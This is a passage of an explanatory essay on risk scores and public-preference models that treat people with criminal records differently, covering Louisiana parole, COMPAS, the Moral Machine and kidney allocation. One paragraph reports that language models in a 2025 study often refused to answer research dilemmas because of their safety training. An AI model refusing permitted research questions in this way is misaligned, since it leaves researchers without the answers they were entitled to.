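Alonzo Allen had the same score and a similar criminal history. He was serving forty years for drug offences and for carrying a gun, and the state had revoked his parole twice. But his hearing was in 2021, before the new law. The warden told the board that Allen had kept taking classes even after they could no longer shorten his sentence. A board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong about him, and Allen said it was. The board voted unanimously to parole him. Nearly four years later he was sober, working as a truck driver, and had not broken the terms of his release.

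Allen's success doesn't prove that his score was wrong. If 40 out of 100 people with his rating reoffend, he may be one of the 60 who don't. The score can't identify which people those are. At a hearing, the parole board can try to by considering facts the score leaves out, such as why a man keeps going to class when he gets nothing for it. The board may not be very good at this, but Alexander never got a hearing.

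### How a record becomes a probability

In 2021, LSU's researchers were developing newer versions of TIGER that used logistic regression, a technique the Malaysian sentencing software may also use. The example below shows the calculation with invented weights. Its inputs are similar to those ProPublica reported, which include a prisoner's offences, age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole revocations.

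Frank sold drugs. Gus killed his business partner in a quarrel.

| Item | Weight | Frank | Gus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| First arrest before eighteen | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |
| No steady job before prison | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Each earlier parole revocation | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Drug offence (theft = 0) | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Homicide (theft = 0) | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| **Total** | | **0** | **−3.0** |

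The formula then turns each total into a probability between 0 and 1:

probability of reoffending = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Frank's total of 0 gives 50 per cent, and Gus's total of −3 gives about 5 per cent. If "low" means under 40 per cent, only Gus can have a hearing.

Researchers set the weights in a real model by fitting it to the records of people released from prison. If people with a revocation went back to prison more often than the model predicted, the weight for revocations goes up. To test their model, LSU's researchers divided their data into ten parts, fitted the model on nine and tried it on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested it on each part. This guards against weights that only fit the quirks of one set of prisoners.

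None of these weights measures blame. Gus's −1.0 for killing his partner means that, in the invented data, killers came back less often than thieves with otherwise similar histories. Likewise, the 0.5 for Frank's revocation doesn't measure how wrong it was for him to break his curfew. But without it, his total would be −0.5, his probability would be 38 per cent, and he would get a hearing.

The same applies to the 0.4 for having had no steady job. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia School of Law, told ProPublica that using employment history this way implies that poor people should be less eligible for parole.

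Someone has to choose the cut-off. If it is 40 per cent, then among people just above it, the state holds about three who would not reoffend for every two who would. If it is 10 per cent, the ratio is about nine to one. Which ratio is acceptable depends on how bad the feared offences are, how bad it is to keep people in prison needlessly, and what counts as reoffending. The Louisiana Department of Public Safety & Corrections counts a return to prison for breaking parole conditions as well as for a new crime. If TIGER's data did the same, a return for breaking curfew counted the same as a return for robbing a shop.

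### When the worse crime carries the lower risk

Nordyke and Shihadeh found a similar pattern in their own data. Nordyke said that none of the second-degree murderers released over fifteen years had returned to prison, and he thought that at most two of the first-degree murderers had, one of them for drunk driving. He concluded that a second-degree murderer would be a better choice of neighbour than a drug user or a drunk driver.

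The zero needs some caution because second-degree murder in Louisiana normally brings life without parole, so those who got out were probably few, old and carefully chosen. LSU gives the finding as a remark by Nordyke and doesn't say how many people it covers. But in national follow-up studies by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the federal agency for crime figures, police also rearrested people released after property crimes more often than people released after homicide, though the gap was smaller.

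Almost anyone would say Gus deserves more punishment than Frank, but the score ranks Frank first. A parole board couldn't learn what either man deserves even from a model that predicted perfectly who would reoffend.

This makes one of the main arguments for Louisiana's rule puzzling. Governor Jeff Landry, who campaigned for the change, said that early release is a slap in the face to crime victims. That is a complaint about what offenders deserve, since they don't serve the punishment the judge announced. If it is a good reason to restrict parole, it applies most strongly to people who did the most harm. A risk score can let those people through while stopping a man who sold drugs. The bill's author, state senator Patrick McMath, gave the more practical reason that hopeless petitions were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release. A score would at least reduce the number of petitions,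 but the board's caseload had already fallen by 40 per cent between 2016 and 2023, according to its own reports.

### Can a score register reform?

The Congressional Research Service's *Risk and Needs Assessment in the Criminal Justice System* (2015) distinguishes static risk factors, which do not change, from dynamic ones, which can. Age at first arrest is static, while a drug habit is dynamic. If every input is static, a prisoner's score is the same on his last day as on his first, whatever he did in between. According to ProPublica, most of TIGER's inputs are static, and none reflects what people have done in prison to rehabilitate themselves.

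The score leaves out the corrections department's programmes, which is a fault even if risk is all that matters. The department runs them because it believes they reduce reoffending. If they do, the score will overestimate the risk of the people they helped.

The obvious remedy is to add conduct in prison to the formula, and tools with dynamic items, meaning ones that can change over time, have existed for years. CSG Justice Center's *Risk Instruments Guide* (2020) describes a "fourth generation" of instruments that assess risk but also focus on treatment and supervision, and that leave room for professional judgement. Such items don't guarantee accuracy, though. *Validating the Minnesota Level of Supervision/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI)* examined 131,899 assessments made with one of the most widely used risk and needs tools and found that its predictive accuracy was only weak to moderate.

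Suppose the designers of Frank's model add an item for completing a two-year course, and fitting the model to the data gives the item a weight of −0.3. Completing the course lowers his probability from 50 to 43 per cent, and he is still a moderate risk. The size of the reduction depends on how past graduates behaved, not on how hard Frank worked. If graduates did no better than other prisoners, completing the course will not lower his probability.

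A certificate is also a poor measure of change. Once a course counts towards release, prisoners who haven't changed will enrol too, so completing it will predict less about reoffending. Other prisoners may have no course to take. The corrections department says about half of the people serving state sentences are in local jails, where such programmes have historically been rare. A model that records only "no course completed" could not distinguish prisoners who refused a course from those whose jail never offered one.

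Adding conduct would still be an improvement, because it would give Alexander a way to affect his score and a reason to keep trying. He said that prisoners who had lost hope of reducing their time had turned to drugs and violence. But the score would still capture only the part of reform that shows up as lower risk. Pearl Wise, who served on the parole board until 2023, said that prisoners deserve the opportunity to show they have changed. She was talking about what the state owes people who have done what it asked, and a man can be owed that opportunity even if his statistical risk is still moderate. Adding another item to the formula can't settle such a claim. The board would have to hear him, treat the score as one piece of evidence, and have the power to disagree with it.

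The score may also raise a constitutional problem. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, pointed out that the US Constitution forbids laws that increase a punishment after the fact. The chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence, and a score that a prisoner can't lower appears to take that chance away. No court seems to have tested this argument. Law360's *Inmates Sue La. DOC Over Systemic Overdetention* (2026) reports a proposed class action against the department in August 2026, but that case is about prisoners it allegedly held past their release dates.

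### What has happened since

Louisiana's *RS 15:574.2*, the statute that contains the five conditions, still requires a low rating after amendments in 2025.

In Landry's first two years in office, the board held 714 hearings and freed 185 people, down from 1,785 hearings and 858 releases in the two years before, according to Verite News. The release rate fell from roughly one in two hearings to one in four. TIGER can explain some of the drop in hearings but not the drop in the release rate, since prisoners subject to the new law had to pass the test before they could get a hearing. The unanimity rule and five new board members are more likely reasons. The board's director, Francis Abbott, also pointed out that reforms in 2017 had released many of the easier cases, which left a higher share of people convicted of violent and sexual crimes.

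One of the hearings shows that a human board can also give reform too little weight. Ray Soileau was near the end of a fourteen-year sentence for punching his mother and fighting the police who came to arrest him. His mother, who has one leg and poor health, asked the board to send him home because she needed his help. An assistant chief from the police force that arrested him also supported his release. Four of the five members voted yes, but the fifth considered him a danger to his family, and her vote alone kept him in prison. She may have been right, but under the new law he must wait five years instead of two before he can ask again.

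Landry has said that people released early come back "again and again". In the department's 2023 report, the five-year recidivism rate was 22.2 per cent for people released on parole and 40.3 per cent for those who served their full terms. This is evidence against Landry's claim, though it doesn't prove that parole prevents crime. The board tried to choose people who would do well, so they should have done better than the rest even if supervision made no difference. The Crime and Justice Institute, a research organisation, forecasts that the restrictions on parole will double the prison population by 2034 (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026, *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*).

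### COMPAS and the Loomis ruling

The best-known American ruling on risk scores is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's decision in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Police had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including trying to flee an officer. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and mentioned his high risk scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool whose data appeared earlier. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge a score when the company kept its method secret.

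The court let the sentence stand but limited how judges may use a score. They may consider it when deciding, for example, whether someone can safely serve a sentence outside prison, but they may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it must not be the determining factor. Reports containing a score must also include a warning to judges that the method is secret and that the score describes groups of offenders, not the particular person. Louisiana's rule gives a score the decisive role that the Wisconsin court prohibited, but *Loomis* concerns sentencing and binds only Wisconsin courts.

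*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) compared COMPAS scores with what happened to people after their arrests in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, aged 18, took a child's bicycle and scooter worth $80 and had a record of juvenile misdemeanours. Vernon Prater, aged 41, shoplifted $86 worth of tools and had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS rated Borden a high risk and Prater a low one. These ratings didn't follow severity, but they could have been sensible predictions because younger people reoffend more often. Both were wrong, as Prater later broke into a warehouse and Borden had no new charges after two years.

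Borden is black and Prater is white. Across more than 7,000 people, Angwin and colleagues found that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed the analysis and argued that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both findings can be true. Suppose 50 out of 100 people in one group reoffend and 20 out of 100 in another, and that in each group the tool flags 60 per cent of those who reoffend, and 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, which is 40 per cent of those who would not have reoffended. In the second it flags 20 people, 8 of them wrongly, which is 10 per cent. Researchers soon proved that an imperfect tool can't equalise all these rates when the groups reoffend at different rates, so someone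 has to decide which kind of equality matters more.

The European Union has gone further than Wisconsin. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling (using software to evaluate someone from personal data) or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts. Other systems for predicting reoffending count as high-risk, and their makers will have to meet the same duties as makers of sentencing software. It isn't obvious whether the ban would cover TIGER, because its score uses convictions, which are objective facts, as well as a patchy work history, which is closer to a profile.

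### Security levels in Michigan

Michigan plans to use a prediction for a narrower purpose, to help assign prisoners to security levels. On 1 December 2026 its corrections department is due to start piloting a tool for this in selected men's prisons. It developed the tool with Recidiviz, a non-profit technology organisation that works with agencies in 19 states. Mathews (2026), in *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*, reports that the tool will estimate the risk of future violence and take in new data continuously, whereas the current system collects data on a schedule. The state has about 32,000 prisoners and four security levels for the general population.

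The prediction fits the decision better here than in Louisiana. A prison has to separate people who are likely to attack others, regardless of what they deserve, and recent behaviour is an obvious thing to consider. The department says it wants levels to match prisoners' current behaviour and needs. If the tool works as described, a man who has become calmer could move to a lower level, whereas Alexander's score did not change.

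The department expects the tool to predict violence about 30 per cent more accurately. The size of that improvement depends on the measure. If 10 out of 100 prisoners whom the old system flagged went on to be violent, a 30 per cent improvement might mean 13. The Russian-language report *Мичиган запускает ИИ-алгоритм для сортировки заключённых по уровню опасности* says that the department has not disclosed the data behind its figure, and that staff committees used to make these decisions. A Ukrainian report on the pilot, bzh.life's *У в'язницях США штучний інтелект прогнозуватиме, наскільки небезпечними можуть бути ув'язнені*, says it is also unclear whether the software will decide or only recommend.

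Even a narrow use can affect a prisoner's chances of reform. FOX 2's *Michigan prisons using AI to determine inmate potential for violence* describes Level I as allowing the most freedom of movement and focusing on education and preparing for release. At Level V, staff watch prisoners closely and restrict their movement most. Every level offers violence prevention classes, but prisoners at lower levels may have more access to job training and higher education. A man whom the tool wrongly puts at Level V may therefore have fewer ways to show that he has changed, and staff will catch more of his small infractions because they watch him more closely. If the tool then counts those infractions, its first mistake will make his next rating worse.

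## The criminal in the Moral Machine experiment

The weights in a sentencing table, a tenant filter or a risk score come from a commission, a landlord or past data. They could also come from public opinion. The best-known attempt to collect public opinion for machine ethics is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. One of the possible victims is "the criminal".

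Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories. The experiment's website opened in June 2016. Each dilemma shows two versions of the same accident, in which the car either stays on course and kills one group or swerves and kills the other. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer.

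Each group has one to five members, drawn from twenty characters. These include an ordinary man and woman, a boy, a girl, a baby in a stroller, elderly and overweight people, athletes, doctors, executives, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, the criminal, a dog and a cat. A session consists of thirteen dilemmas. Twelve test six contrasts, such as young against old or many against few, and the other is completely random. The software also varies whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians are crossing on a red or a green light.

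One of the six contrasts is "social value". Before anyone had voted, the designers put the criminal and the homeless person in the lowest of its three levels, below the ordinary man and woman. Pregnant women, doctors and executives were in the highest. Awad and colleagues say in their supplementary notes that the levels represent widespread perceptions, and that the researchers don't endorse valuing some people above others.

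### Where the criminal ranked

The main results are differences in probability. For example, respondents were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young group than an elderly one. Because the software combined the other features at random, their influence should average out, leaving the effect of age.

The researchers assessed single characters using only the random dilemmas with one character alone on one side. They compared how often respondents spared that character with how often they spared a lone adult man or woman. Respondents spared a lone girl 15 percentage points more often than a lone adult, and a lone cat 16 points less often. If they spared the adult in a hypothetical 40 per cent of these dilemmas, they would spare the girl in 55 per cent and the cat in 24 per cent.

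The criminal came second from last, between the dog and the cat. Every other human character, including the homeless person, ranked above the dog.

The ranking shows that respondents penalized the criminal heavily compared with an ordinary adult. It doesn't show that most people would run over a criminal to save a dog, because it compares how the two fared against random opponents, who were often a larger group. Some of the dilemmas about humans and pets put criminals and dogs on opposite sides, but the ranking leaves those out.

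The criminal's rank was also a by-product. Awad and colleagues say that characters such as criminals mostly served to make the dilemmas less repetitive. They left the criminal out of their estimate for social status, which compares homeless people with executives. Their result about lawfulness doesn't measure the criminal's rank either, because it concerns pedestrians who cross on red, and any character can cross legally or illegally.

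### Two people with the same label

The Moral Machine uses the same criminal character for a man who shot a shop assistant ten minutes ago and is running across the road with the gun in his hand, and for a woman whose only offence is a burglary twelve years ago. Like a yes/no field for a criminal record, the character leaves out the offence, its severity, its date and whether a court has convicted anyone.

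Respondents had to imagine the rest. Suppose a share *p* of them pictured someone like the gunman and the others someone like the woman. Then:

average effect = *p* × effect for the gunman + (1 − *p*) × effect for the woman

The experiment measures only the average. If it were −0.15, all of these explanations would fit equally well:

| Share picturing the gunman | Effect for the gunman | Effect for the woman | Average |
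|---|---|---|---|
| Any | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| 50% | −0.30 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 75% | −0.22 | +0.06 | −0.15 |

In the first row, respondents hold a burglary from twelve years ago against the woman as much as they hold the shooting against the gunman. In the second, they treat her like anyone else, and in the third they slightly favour her. Forty million more decisions would make the average more precise but wouldn't show which row is correct. To find that out, the researchers would have to describe the crime to respondents. Researchers studying kidney allocation have at least told respondents how many serious crimes a patient committed.

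The label "criminal" may also mean different things in different countries. Awad and colleagues found that people from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. People who distrust the courts may likewise think less badly of someone the courts have convicted, but the experiment can't test this. The optional survey covered age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, but not criminal records, so nobody knows how people with convictions voted.

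### Turning the votes into a driving rule

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the same website's data to build a system that could choose for the car. They argued that since ethicists don't agree on the right principles, a machine can use a summary of what people prefer. They had 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, or about fourteen each.

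The system describes each outcome by 23 numbers. Twenty of them count the characters of each type, so one is the number of criminals. The others record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are in total. For each voter, a fitting procedure estimates a weight for every number, and the weights add up to a score for each outcome. The model then assumes:

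probability that the voter prefers A to B = Φ(score of A − score of B)

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 per cent, and a difference of 1 gives about 84 per cent. The procedure picks the weights that make the voter's actual choices as likely as possible.

Next, the system averages the weights of all 1.3 million voters. In an emergency, according to *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), the car would multiply each option's features by these averages, add up the results and choose the option with the highest score.

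Noothigattu and colleagues don't report the average weight for the criminal, so suppose that sparing an ordinary adult is worth 1, a dog 0.5 and a criminal 0.4, with everyone crossing legally. The car would spare the dog rather than the criminal. It would spare one ordinary adult rather than two criminals, who are worth 0.8 together, but it would spare three criminals, who are worth 1.2, rather than the one adult.

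A car that uses the weight would then need a definition of "criminal", which the survey left open and nobody voted on. If it means anyone with a conviction, the woman with the old burglary is worth 0.4, even if most voters were thinking of an armed robber. The model also adds features up, as the tenant's points score does, so her twelve law-abiding years can't make the conviction count for less.

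Another problem with averaging is that it can leave a minority with no influence. Suppose nine voters out of ten value a criminal at 0.3 and an ordinary adult at 1, while the tenth values both at 1. The average for the criminal is 0.37, so the car kills the criminal every time it has to choose between the two. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) studies voting rules that would give such minorities a fairer share of influence over a series of decisions. These rules are a good idea for a committee that hands out grants every month, but on the road they could mean that the car treats the criminal as an equal in one accident and not in the next.

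The models of individual voters are also rough. Noothigattu and colleagues tested their method on simulated voters whose true weights they knew. With twenty features and thirty choices per voter, the estimated weights led to the same winner as the true ones in 74.6 per cent of cases. The real voters made about half as many choices, and the criminal would have appeared in only some of them. The researchers expect many of the errors to cancel out across a million people, and later work that estimated all the voters' weights together improved the predictions. Noothigattu and colleagues also report that the averaged model agreed with the full set of voter models in 98.2 per cent of two-way choices. But that figure only measures how little the averaging changed, so it would be just as high if every voter had misunderstood the question.

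Noothigattu and colleagues openly questioned whether features like gender and profession should decide who lives and who dies. They intended the vote to apply only after every technical way of avoiding the accident had failed and only where the law left the matter open. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* warns that its own results don't show that such models are fit to automate moral reasoning.

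### Should a car consider a criminal record at all?

A self-driving car might estimate a pedestrian's age from her height and the way she moves, but it couldn't see that she committed a burglary twelve years ago. To find her criminal record, it would have to recognise her face, search a database and match the right entry in the fraction of a second before the crash. The Arroyo case shows how much can go wrong in such a search even when a landlord has days to check the result. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their dilemmas make the technologically unrealistic assumption that the car identifies every character with certainty.

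Better sensors might one day solve the technical problem, but the woman's criminal record would still be irrelevant. She doesn't deserve less protection because of it, since her sentence for the burglary didn't include a greater chance of dying in traffic, just as it didn't include the loss of medical care. Even if she were likely to steal again, that wouldn't justify counting her record, because it would be monstrous to kill her to protect somebody's jewellery.

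The gunman is a harder case. If the car must kill either him or a bystander, many people would say he should die, because he has just shot someone and may shoot again. But that argument depends on the danger he poses now, and would apply equally if he had never been in trouble before today. Similarly, if a man had cut the car's brakes, it would seem unfair to kill a passer-by to save him, because he caused the danger, whether or not he had a criminal record.

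In 2016 the German transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission to draw up ethical rules for automated driving. Its fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, theologians and engineers, and it published its report, *Automated and Connected Driving*, in June 2017. According to a summary by iMOVE Australia, a transport research organisation, the commission ruled out any distinction between people in unavoidable accidents based on "personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)".

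A criminal record isn't among the examples in brackets, but the reason behind the rule applies to it too. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich, commission member Christoph Lütge bases the rule on the principle that human dignity is inviolable. Convicted people keep their dignity, so the principle protects them as well, even though people choose to commit crimes and don't choose their age.

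Under the same rule, as Awad and colleagues quote it, those who help create a traffic risk "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". A car that followed the German rules could therefore consider who had caused the danger, but it would not use a count of criminals. In Noothigattu and colleagues' system, where legal constraints come before the vote, the designers would have to delete the criminal count, along with the features for age, gender and fitness.

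### What people choose when equality is an option

The Moral Machine does not give people the option of treating everyone the same. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this made people seem to favour discrimination more than they do. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how cars should be programmed. About half had to choose one group over another, and 87.7 per cent of them chose to save women over men. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9 per cent did.

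A second study, with 843 Americans, described the equal option as deciding who lives and who dies without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8) and social status (84.7). The exception was lawfulness, where 53.1 per cent wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. In a third study, 89.9 per cent would rather allow a car that ignored personal features on the road than one that used them.

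Bigman and Gray didn't ask about the criminal, but their results suggest two guesses. If people think of a criminal as someone of low status, as the Moral Machine's designers did, most would probably want the car to ignore the label. If they think of him as someone who is breaking the law, about half might count it against him. The woman with the old burglary isn't breaking the law by crossing the road, so the result for status seems the better guide to her case.

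Awad and his co-authors replied to Bigman and Gray in the same issue of *Nature*. They pointed out that the first study's equal option sounded more attractive because it was the only one without the word "kill". An equally accurate wording would have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". When the second study described it less flatteringly, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. They also defended forced choices as a way to measure how much people care about one consideration when it conflicts with another.

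After a session, visitors to the Moral Machine could open a page with a slider for each of the nine main preferences, where the middle position meant equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the strong preferences for saving humans, larger groups, the young and lawful pedestrians remained. Social status was the only clear reversal. People had favoured executives over the homeless in the dilemmas, but they most often chose equality on the slider. The researchers concluded that the dilemmas may reveal a bias that people would be unhappy to see a car act on.

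The criminal may be another case of the same bias, since the experiment placed him at the lowest level of social value, along with the homeless person. But respondents had no slider to correct their choices about him.

The reply also repeated that the researchers wanted policymakers to know what citizens prefer, so that they could anticipate which deaths would cause outrage. The original paper had already warned against treating the results as definitive, because the respondents had chosen to take part and were mostly young, educated men. The public's dislike of "criminals" tells a minister that she may have to defend a rule that protects them, but it doesn't show that the rule is wrong.

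### Repeating the experiment with language models

Researchers have since given LLMs the same kind of dilemma. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) tested ChatGPT and other models that newer ones have long since replaced. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) tested whether a model's choices change with the language of the question. It defines a model's moral bias by the nine main preferences, none of which concerns criminals, so always sacrificing the criminal would not affect a model's score.

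Adding the criminal to a multilingual test would require careful translation. In French law, a *crime* is the most serious class of offence, so *un criminel* may suggest someone worse than "a criminal" does in English. If a model treated him more harshly in French, the word's stronger meaning might be the reason.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) compared two specially trained agents, one "rational" and one "moral", with the human results. In early tests the models frequently refused to answer because of their safety training. The researchers needed answers for the comparison, but refusing to say whether a criminal or a dog should die could be the closest equivalent to the equal option that Bigman and Gray's respondents preferred. It could also be a habit of avoiding violent subjects, and we can't tell which from the refusal alone.

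With an LLM, a researcher could easily replace the label "criminal" with a description of the person's crime. She could describe the gunman in one version of a dilemma and the woman with the old burglary in another, then compare how often the model spares each. Equal rates would not show whether the model failed to distinguish the two crimes or distinguished them but treated the difference as irrelevant to what a car should do.

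## Choosing who gets a kidney when a patient has committed serious crimes

About 100,000 people in the United States need a kidney transplant, and there are too few donors for all of them. To study how a machine might choose between patients, researchers have asked people to make the choice, much as the Moral Machine did with car accidents. Estimating people's values from their choices between described cases is called preference elicitation. Some of the kidney studies tell people how many serious crimes each patient has committed. Hospitals already use software to match donors with patients, so weights from such a survey would be fairly easy to use.

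### From a survey to a kidney exchange

Many patients have a relative who would give them a kidney but is medically incompatible. A kidney exchange lets these patients swap donors. Suppose Kim has blood type A and a donor with type B, while Hugo and Ines both have type B and donors with type A. Kim can swap with Hugo or Ines, but not both. Two people get a kidney either way, and the standard algorithm picks Hugo or Ines arbitrarily, depending on details of the software.

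In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used public opinion to break such ties. They first asked 100 people recruited online to name four patient features that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age appeared in eighty answers as something that should count. A criminal record appeared in nine answers as something that should count and in four as something that shouldn't.

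The researchers kept only the three most popular categories, which were age, health-related behaviour and general health. Criminal records dropped out because few people thought of them, although those who did favoured counting them by about two to one. Freedman and colleagues pointed out that 30 people might have said yes if asked directly. Whether a system considers a patient's crimes could therefore depend on whether its designers asked an open question or gave people a list.

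In the next survey, 289 people chose between patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. These features make eight kinds of patient and 28 pairs, and everyone judged all 28. The researchers turned the choices into a score for each kind of patient. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then uses the scores to choose among the ways of reaching that number.

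The researchers simulated five years of matching. The standard algorithm found a match for about 62 per cent of each kind of patient, while the new one matched the highest-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring. The difference mostly affected patients who were already hard to match, such as those with blood type O. When they replaced the scores with almost equal ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the results barely changed.

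A penalty for crimes would work in the same way. If Hugo and Ines are alike except that Hugo once committed a robbery, any penalty, however small, gives Ines the kidney. The size of the penalty therefore hardly matters in a tie-breaker compared with the decision to include one.

Larger penalties, which could override the number of transplants, would also reduce the supply of kidneys. Hugo's donor will give a kidney only if Hugo receives one, so turning Hugo away loses a kidney that could have gone to someone else. Freedman and colleagues avoided such penalties because their survey had never asked people to compare different numbers of patients, not because of the lost kidneys. They described the project as a proof of concept and did not recommend using their weights in a real exchange, where patients, donors and surgeons should have a say.

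### What a crime costs in years and children

Like the voting system for self-driving cars, the usual model adds up weighted features. The total is the patient's utility, as in this example with invented weights:

utility = 0.1 × years of life gained + 0.5 × dependents − 0.8 × serious crimes

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents | Serious crimes | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo | 15 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 + 1.0 − 0.8 = 1.7 |
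| Ines | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

The difference between the utilities gives the probability that a person will choose Hugo:

probability of choosing Hugo = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Hugo's utility − Ines's utility)))

The difference is 0.5, so the probability is 62 per cent. If Hugo had committed two serious crimes, his utility would be 0.9 and the probability 43 per cent. An algorithm that always picks the patient with the higher utility would give the kidney to Hugo in the first case and to Ines in the second.

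Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from match results. The model gives each patient a positive score, and the chance of choosing Hugo is his score divided by the sum of both scores. This is the same formula if each score is e raised to the patient's utility.

Dividing one weight by another gives an exchange rate. In this model, a serious crime offsets 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 years of life, or 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 dependents. Anyone who uses these weights is committed to the view that a robbery cancels eight years of somebody's life, though few people would say so openly.

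The weights come from people's choices. Suppose 100 people compare two patients who differ only in that one has committed a serious crime, and 69 choose the other patient. The weight of a crime is the natural logarithm of 69/31, or 0.8. When patients differ in more features, a fitting procedure finds the weights, as it did for the Moral Machine's voters.

Those 69 choices could come from different groups of people. All 100 may care moderately about the crime, or 38 may refuse ever to give the kidney to someone who had committed a serious crime while the other 62 think crimes are irrelevant and split evenly, 31 each way. Since 38 + 31 = 69, the estimated weight is 0.8 in both cases. But in the second case, nobody thinks that eight years of life make up for a crime. If the patient with the crime stood to gain eight more years than the other, the model would predict an even split, but 62 of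 the 100 would choose him.

In the model, each feature also adds or subtracts the same amount regardless of the others. This did not quite hold in Freedman and colleagues' data. They gave the healthy young light drinker a score of 1. Cancer alone lowered the score to 0.236, and heavy drinking alone to 0.103. If the effects on utility added up, the scores would multiply, and a patient with both would get 0.024. Their direct estimate was 0.036, so a second disadvantage lowered the score by a somewhat smaller proportion than it would have alone. If crimes behave similarly, the proportion by which Hugo's robbery lowers his score will depend on how much he drinks.

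### Twenty people explain their choices

A survey records which patient people choose but not why. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans between January and July 2024 and asked them to think aloud. Each was to imagine joining a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys. They discussed which features should count, then chose between patients described by six of them:

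- years of life the transplant would add;
- number of dependents;
- obesity;
- weekly working hours after the transplant;
- years on the waiting list;
- number of past serious crimes.

Six participants thought a patient's criminal history was important, and they mainly had serious violent crimes in mind. Others thought social factors such as a criminal record were medically irrelevant, unfair to use, or already affected by bias in society, which would then also affect who got a kidney. Two people appear on both sides in Keswani and colleagues' account, possibly because the objections also covered factors such as a patient's job.

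Participants' reasons for considering past behaviour concerned either risk or desert. Some asked whether a heavy drinker would look after a new kidney, which is a question about future risk. Others wanted to hold patients responsible for what they had done. A burglary from twelve years ago is almost no help in predicting whether a patient will take her medication, so people who count it against her are probably thinking about desert.

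The participants' reasoning rarely fit the linear model. Ten of the 20 used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it. The last column of this table shows, with invented examples, how the same habits could apply to crimes.

| What participants did | Assumption it breaks | A parallel with crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Treated one dependent and two as equal | Each extra unit adds the same amount | Only the first crime matters |
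| Ignored a two-year difference in waiting time | Every difference counts | One crime more or less is too little to matter |
| Counted dependents only if they were young | A feature's weight doesn't depend on other features | A crime counts only if the patient was an adult |
| Added up points, or let one feature decide | Everyone combines features in the same way | One person subtracts points for a crime, another rules the patient out |
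| Changed their minds while explaining | Preferences are stable | Someone stops counting a crime after thinking about the sentence already served |
| Asked for more information | The listed features are enough to decide | Someone wants to know what the crime was |

The errors can be large for patients with unusual histories. In the linear model, five serious crimes lower Hugo's score by 4 points, the same weight the model gives to 40 years of life. If a person cares only whether Hugo has committed any serious crimes, five should lower his score no more than one would.

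Most participants said that giving each feature a priority weight described their approach well. None could supply precise weights, but they could say that one feature mattered more than another. That might be enough for a tie-breaker, since Freedman and colleagues found that the patients' ranking mattered much more than the size of their scores.

A supporter of the linear model could reply that it only has to predict what people choose, and that a simple formula may do so well even if nobody thinks in formulas. Keswani and colleagues answer that people also want a machine to reach its decisions in a way they recognise. One participant worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process" and might rank priorities differently. For criminal records, I think the stronger answer is that a patient needs to know why he didn't get the kidney. "Your crime lowered your priority by eight years'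 worth" is a poor explanation if the people whose choices set that weight either ruled him out completely or didn't care about his crime.

The interviews give better evidence about whether crimes should count than about how much they should count. Each person made only three choices. Two of these were the same for everybody, and in one of those two, neither patient had committed a crime. The interviews also can't show how common each view is among the public, because they covered only twenty people, who were recruited online and were fairly liberal on average.

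### Preferences that don't stay put

While talking, four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One first said working hours shouldn't count, then noticed that they seemed to indicate how good a patient's life would be after the operation. Six participants were uncertain about their judgements, and some of them said more information might change their answer.

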